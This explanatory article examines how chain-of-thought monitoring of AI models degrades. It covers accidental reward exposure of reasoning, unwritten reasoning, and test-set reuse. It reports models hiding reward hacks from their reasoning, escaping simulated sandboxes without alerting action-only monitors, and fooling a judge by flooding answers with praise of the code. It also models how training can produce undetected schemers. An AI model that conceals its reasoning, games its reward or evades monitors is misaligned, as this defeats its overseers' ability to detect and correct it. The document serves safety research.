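Companies that try to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward have sometimes failed. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article by the safety research group Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's disclosures of such failures. Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, was also exposed to oversight, apparently because of a miscommunication.

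The 8% figure is a share of the text and does not measure the damage. Exposure matters only where the reward function responded to something in the reasoning, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues it does most harm where that response conflicted with what the output reward encouraged. A small share could still do harm if it included the tasks on which the model was cheating. Redwood Research worries that people may now misread the affected models, for instance by mistaking deliberate misbehaviour for an accident because the reasoning looks innocent. Models trained on those models' reasoning could also learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely heavily on readable reasoning.

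OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. It investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. It now has a system that detects such grading automatically. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion. Its author writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

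Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a direct estimate of what such pressure can do. It analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. If the signs in the solutions track the amount of cheating, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

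In a comparable run where the reward function had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is stronger evidence of causation than a before-and-after measurement on a single model. The effect was milder than in OpenAI's experiment, since the reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end.

### Other reasons that reasoning becomes harder to monitor

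A chain of thought can become less useful to a monitor even if no reward depends on it, because a model that can solve a problem without writing has less need to write down a plan. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this ability has grown sharply. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for every model AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

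Much of this comes from *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success at this stage by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. This ability to reason without writing is a by-product of making models better, and keeping the reasoning out of the reward will not prevent it.

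Models have also gained more control over what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models were poor at following instructions about how to reason. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Its tests used explicit instructions, so they measure this ability but not how often models use it unprompted.

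The causes are harder to separate here. OpenAI finds that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Neither requires a monitor in the reward, but text from a model that had learned to hide its plans could train another model to do the same. OpenAI also calls control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so.

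More direct measurements compare a monitor's verdicts with what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones scores 0.86, and one that flags everything scores 0. GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to its system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Finding out why such a score fell would take a comparison like Google's, between runs that differ only in whether the reward function could see the reasoning.

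Monitors that ignore the reasoning are not yet a dependable substitute. AISI had models try to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with 32% for an unnamed newer model and less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude episodes in which the model refused to try, as Mythos 5.2 did 64% of the time. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

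Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected. However, the monitor still has an advantage on harder tasks, and it caught nearly every escape attempt that required the most complex actions.

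## Whether to train on a check or keep it for testing

A developer with a useful monitor can add its verdicts to the reward or save it for testing the finished model. MacDermott illustrates how much the choice can matter with the example of a developer who has a long list of training ideas. One in ten produces an *aligned* model, which has the aims its developers intended, and the rest produce misaligned ones. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

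Suppose she picks ideas at random, discards every model that fails and stops at the first pass. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. A model that passes therefore has an even chance of being aligned:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

She could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the loss. MacDermott supposes that the test is easy to evade, so training can make any model pass by slightly changing its weights, without changing its aims. All 1,000 models then pass but only 100 are aligned, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned.

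Filtering does better here partly because the test is assumed to be easy to evade. If it were hard to evade, training on it might turn misaligned models into aligned ones, which filtering never does. Filtering is also expensive, because only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs five or six complete training runs, on average, to get one she can keep.

The 50% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose every idea starts from the same pretrained model, and what that model has already learned determines whether all of the results are aligned (a 10% chance) or none are. The test still errs independently each time. If she keeps trying, she will eventually get a pass in either case, so getting a pass is not in itself evidence of alignment, and the chance is still 10%. The number of failures before the pass is evidence, however. If the attempts were independent, a failure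 would be evidence only about the model she threw away, but here it is evidence about all of them. Each failure divides the odds of alignment by nine and each pass multiplies them by nine, so a single failure cancels a pass.

Developers also learn from failures and adjust the next attempt. If these adjustments raise the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%, a model that passes has a 25% chance of being aligned. If the share reaches 90%, that chance falls back to 10%, even though the developers never put the test in the loss.

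### How repeated use wears out a test set

A check can also become less reliable when developers keep running it on the same test cases and selecting candidates that scored well by luck, as with the certified networks tuned on the test set. How much this matters depends on whether the developers chose their candidates before or after seeing any scores.

If she fixes a list of *m* models in advance and tests them all on the same *n* cases, a standard bound says that every measured accuracy will be within

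τ = √(ln(2*m*/β) / (2*n*))

of the true one, except with probability β. With 10,000 cases and β = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Testing many more models costs little because *m* appears only inside a logarithm.

The bound fails when earlier scores influence later candidates. Suppose a developer tests 500 classifiers that guess yes or no at random. On 10,000 cases, each will score about 0.4 points away from 50% by luck. She keeps those that scored above 50%, reverses the answers of those that scored below, and takes a majority vote of all 500. The small margins add up, and the vote scores about 57% on the test set, although its true accuracy is 50%. For 501 models fixed in advance, the bound would have allowed an error of only 2.2 points. But the voting classifier is one of 2<sup>500</sup> that she might have built, depending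 on the scores, and with that value of *m* the bound allows an error of 13 points.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, ran a more realistic version. They generated 10,000 random attributes that had nothing to do with the labels and split the data into training and holdout sets of 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets but did no better than chance on fresh data. Checking each attribute against the holdout set made the final test unreliable, even though it looks like good practice.

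*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure called Thresholdout that limits what the analyst learns about the holdout set. The analyst submits a classifier, and Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold (such as 0.04, plus some random noise), it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

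The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, if few of the classifiers overfit the training data. In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout set, although the researchers used less noise than their proof requires.

A related result is that if everything the developer has learned from the test set so far fits in *k* bits, the probability that her next result is badly misleading rises by a factor of at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>. A developer who hears only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass learns almost nothing before then. Every earlier verdict was a fail, so she tries the same models in the same order as she would from a list written beforehand. Over 20 attempts, her risk of a pass through luck in the test cases is at most 20 times the risk for one. If she carried on after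 passes and used each verdict to choose the next model, the factor after 20 verdicts could reach 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. She would learn far more than one bit each time if she read the individual cases that a model failed.

Test sets have stayed more reliable in practice than the worst case suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a 2019 study of more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. The study compared final rankings, based on separate data, with the public rankings entrants could see while they worked, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such harm in about 60% of automatic searches for training settings, and some in the rest. Both papers point out that overfitting a test set is harder when the task has many classes. According to *On Hyperparameter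 Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), nobody had previously isolated the effect of tuning settings directly on the test set of a widely used benchmark.

Kaggle entrants saw only a score, and most were trying to build good classifiers rather than exploit the ranking. Reinforcement learning against a monitor uses thousands of verdicts and reinforces whatever the monitor approves. The theory also covers only errors caused by chance in the choice of test cases. If a judge wrongly approves programs because they have confident comments, it will do so in any sample, and neither a larger test set nor Thresholdout will help. A developer needs a different check to catch blind spots like this.

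### Training against one monitor and testing with another

Keeping a second check out of training should solve this problem, as long as training against the first doesn't make the second less reliable. In MacDermott's example, if the developer trains on an easily evaded test and then filters with a held-out test that has the same error rates, a model that passes the second test again has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training teaches the model to evade both tests equally well, the chance stays at 10%.

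In 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured how much carries over. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on short programming problems that each came with a public test. The model could pass the test by writing the expected answer into its program. It earned 1 point for passing, minus a penalty proportional to the suspicion score a monitor gave its answer. In many runs, the penalty for the most suspicious answers cancelled the whole point.

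The researchers compared six monitors. Four were judges built from a weaker model (Claude Haiku 3) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat). Each model had one version that read only the output and one that also read the reasoning. The other two monitors were probes, one for deception and one for cheating on these problems. Like Cundy and Gleave's detector, the probes read the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade them only by changing its text. In each run, the researchers trained against at most one monitor and used the others as held-out checks.

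They measured both evasion and degradation. Their measure of evasion is the fall in the average suspicion score that a monitor gives to cheating programs. Their measure of degradation is the fall in

*d*′ = (average score of cheats − average score of honest programs) / standard deviation,

which shows how far apart the two groups are. If training lowers the scores of cheats and honest programs by the same amount, the monitor suffers evasion without degradation, and a lower threshold repairs it.

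Another common measure of this separation is *AUROC*, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen cheat a higher score than a randomly chosen honest program. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before training, the weaker judge had an AUROC of 0.90 and the stronger one 0.99.

In one run, the researchers trained the model against the version of the weaker judge that read its reasoning. The model learned to declare, hundreds of times in one answer, that its code was perfect and excellent. This completely fooled the weaker judge. The stronger judge, which was not used in training, still rated the cheats as suspicious. But the model now wrote the same way when its code was correct, so the stronger judge began to rate honest programs as suspicious too. With access to the reasoning, the stronger judge's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810, and its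 *d*′ from 3.75 to 1.25.

The fall would make the monitor hard to use, even though it sounds modest. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of cheats would have flagged under 1% of honest programs before training and about 51% afterwards. In the same run, the two probes could no longer tell honest programs from cheats at all, because they scored everything as suspicious.

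In other runs, training against the stronger judge made most of the other monitors better at separating cheats from honest programs, and the model rarely fooled that judge. Training against the weaker judge degraded the probes, and training against a probe degraded all the judges, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Most monitors also got slightly worse when the researchers trained the model with no monitor, probably because the model cheated more and wrote differently. The researchers subtracted this effect from the other results.

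Evasion seemed to spread between monitors more than degradation did. If that pattern is general, a developer could make many held-out monitors useful again by choosing new thresholds after training. She would need labelled examples from the trained model, which are hard to get when the monitor is her main way of finding cheats.

All these results come from one model on one kind of task, in a few dozen runs. The error bars are wide, and the main comparisons include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. The model fooled the stronger judge so rarely, and so slightly, that any estimate of what would happen if a model really beat it is an extrapolation. The researchers can't explain why some held-out monitors degraded more than the one they trained against. They could not have predicted before the experiment whether training on judges would help or harm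 probes, and they would not put much weight on any single pairing.

Wong, Engels and Nanda saw evasion carry over between judges from different companies, which makes the general finding easier to believe. A developer therefore needs evidence that her held-out check still works after her own training run, and can't assume it does just because she never trained on it. The damage built up gradually, so running the held-out checks a few times during training would give some warning, though adjusting the run in response would put optimization pressure on those checks too.

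### When training makes an undetected schemer more likely

The stakes are higher if the monitor looks for *scheming*, in which a misaligned model deliberately hides its aims from its developers. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sorts the models a developer might end up with into three groups: aligned models, with probability *A*; schemers that the monitor catches at least some of the time, with probability *W*; and schemers that always evade it, with probability *S*. The paper assumes that training against the monitor eliminates the detectable schemers, so their probability moves to the other two groups.

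How it divides depends on what the training teaches. Let *R* be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers. That ratio was *A*/*S*, and afterwards it is *R* · *A*/*S*. Only two groups remain, so the new probability of an undetected schemer is

*S*′ = *S* / (*S* + *R* · *A*).

This is no higher than *S* only if the denominator is at least 1. Since *A* + *W* + *S* = 1, that requires *R* · *A* ≥ *A* + *W*, or

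*R* ≥ 1 + *W*/*A*.

Suppose 30% of the possible models are aligned, 60% are detectable schemers and 10% are undetectable schemers. The threshold is then 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. The table shows the results, in per cent, for different values of *R*.

| | Aligned | Detected schemer | Undetected schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| After training, *R* = 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| After training, *R* = 1 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
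| After training, *R* = 3 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| After training, *R* = 6 | 95 | 0 | 5 |

At *R* = 1, training raises the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 75%, but it also raises the chance of an undetected schemer from 10% to 25%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer would have done with a detected schemer, which had a 60% chance of occurring without training. If she would have shut it down, it would have done no harm, and training has made things worse. If she would have deployed it anyway, training has cut the chance of deploying a schemer from 70% to 25%.

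She might also have discarded the model and started again. A comment on the post points out that restarting with independent attempts only removes detectable schemers, so the result is exactly the *R* = 1 row. A developer who is determined to deploy something therefore faces a 25% risk either way, and training is better than restarting whenever *R* is above 1. The stricter threshold of 3 applies to a developer who is willing to deploy nothing.

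In MacDermott's example, which fits the same framework, 10% of models are aligned, 81% are misaligned and fail the test, and 9% are misaligned and pass. Training on the easily evaded test leaves 10% aligned and 90% misaligned but passing, so the ratio of aligned to misaligned models among those that pass drops from 10:9 to 1:9, and *R* is 0.1. *R* would have had to be 9.1 for training not to raise the risk.

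The threshold rises with the share of detectable schemers. More examples of bad behaviour may improve training, but they also give it more precise information about which failures the monitor can detect. If many different versions of a model scheme detectably, some are likely to become undetectable under training pressure, but many examples from a single version are less worrying.

These quantities are all hard to measure. A developer could estimate *W* by running the monitor on several versions of a model trained in roughly the same way, such as rejected release candidates. She can't observe *S*, so the 10% in the example is an assumption about what models of that generation could do. To estimate *R*, she could train against some monitors and evaluate with others that she believes fail in different ways, much as Aether Research did. But the result might not apply to situations she didn't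 test. The post concedes that it has replaced one judgement call with another, about how well the training will generalise.

A developer might also have reasons to ignore the threshold. She might keep a detectable schemer, even if training would help, to show others the danger or to study how often models scheme. She might train even if *R* is too low, because other safeguards limit what a schemer could do, or because she is about to give the model so much power that even a detectable schemer would be catastrophic.

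One commenter would avoid training on a check by default, because doing so ruins it as a measurement and nobody has enough independent checks to replace it. The commenter also worries that companies have an incentive to declare success once the monitor stops flagging problems. The reply makes an exception for failures that are frequent but individually minor, such as deliberate underperformance, because continuing to observe the same failure has little value and a model without it would be more useful for safety research.

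### The dispute over training on monitors and internals

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique they use to examine that method. Otherwise, he warns, the model learns to defeat the technique, and developers can no longer see what it is doing just when they most need to know. The essay responds to the experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a penalised agent learned to hide its plans to cheat. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both more aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

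Mowshowitz thinks the rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model applies some pressure. If developers fix every loophole the monitor reveals, the remaining loopholes are the ones it can't detect. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility but had found no evidence of it. This pressure would be much weaker than a penalty in the reward, since it acts only through occasional fixes. Leaving a known loophole open also has an obvious downside.

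John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, extends the objection to training on outputs. Wentworth thinks that training on people's judgements of answers also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and makes the remaining problems harder to find and fix. Wentworth would rather learn how models represent concepts and then write the intended goal directly into the network, though nobody can do this yet. The reward-model experiments, in which policies learned to get high scores from the judge, support the objection, but accepting it would also mean giving up the methods that made current models as helpful as they are.

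Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the LeetCode experiments, defends research on training with *model internals*, such as a probe's reading of the activations. All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Internals might be better for some purposes, because it is hard to tell from outputs whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it knew someone was watching.

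Nanda does not expect every way of training against a probe to be safe. If the probe's weights stay fixed, developers can probably fit a new probe afterwards that still works. But if they refit the probe every hundred steps during training, the model may eventually lose any representation that a probe could read. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe only needs to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn.

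The evidence is thin and mixed. In the LeetCode experiments, the representation drift stayed near the layer that the probe read, which favours Nanda's guess that a developer could still read the model by other means. But the drift appeared even though the policy never received the probe's gradient, and Nanda had hoped that withholding the gradient would make the practice less dangerous. One participant in the discussion predicted that reinforcement learning would be worse than using the gradient, because it would teach the model to avoid probes in general rather than to exploit one probe's quirks.

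Some critics worry less about the research itself than about companies such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), helping leading developers train on internals. Nanda thought this was unlikely to happen soon because it would complicate the training systems that companies have carefully optimised. Another participant estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days' work, and Nanda agreed that this would be less trouble than other ways of training on internals.

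Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, thinks the debate depends on whether developers still have a detector they haven't trained against. A developer who trains on outputs can still look for trouble in the reasoning that led to them, and one who trains on the reasoning can still look at the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing earlier to check, and the model may have learned to disguise its activations. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model's internals. More complex probes may still work after simple ones fail, and a probe for one concept may still work after training against a probe for another.

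They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Nanda is reluctant to abandon a promising line of research because of untested assumptions, and notes that no one has yet shown that interpretability works as a test of alignment. Schoen expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and thinks they should have to show that it doesn't before they adopt it. The Aether results support Schoen, since even the researchers could not predict which monitors would get worse.

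Others argued in 2026 for training on several checks at once, provided that these are strong and fail in different ways. The earlier example of 1,000 behaviours, in which one check let nine bad ones through, shows why this could work. Suppose a second check also passes 1% of bad behaviours, independently of the first. The chance that any of the nine passes both is

1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup> = 8.6%,

so picking the highest reward now gives a good behaviour 91% of the time instead of never. If both checks have the same blind spot, the second adds nothing. The advantage also shrinks as the search widens. With a million possible behaviours in the same proportions, 9,000 bad ones would pass the first check and about 90 would pass both.

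The best evidence for this position is Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could not get a backdoor past two monitors at once. The results with lie detectors also suggest that a check's strength matters. But the models in both cases were weaker than current ones, and the Aether experiment shows that checks as different as a probe and a judge can fail together.

Supporters of this approach also want to replace simple penalties. When a monitor catches a model cheating, the developer can repair the task, drop that answer from training, or have a judge state the principle the model broke and then teach the model that principle directly. Each of these gives the model less reason to hide the behaviour than a penalty for being caught. Supporters would use these methods for reward hacking and careless work, but would generally not deploy a model they had caught scheming.

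Schoen worries that companies would train on models' reasoning to fix everyday faults in their products, and then find that the reasoning no longer reveals scheming when they need it to. Supporters of training on detectors accept that it may be very important to keep some purely for evaluation, but think it might be safe to train on all of them if they are varied enough. Schoen replies that supporters would need a held-out check to find out whether they were right, and that giving it up should be a last resort.
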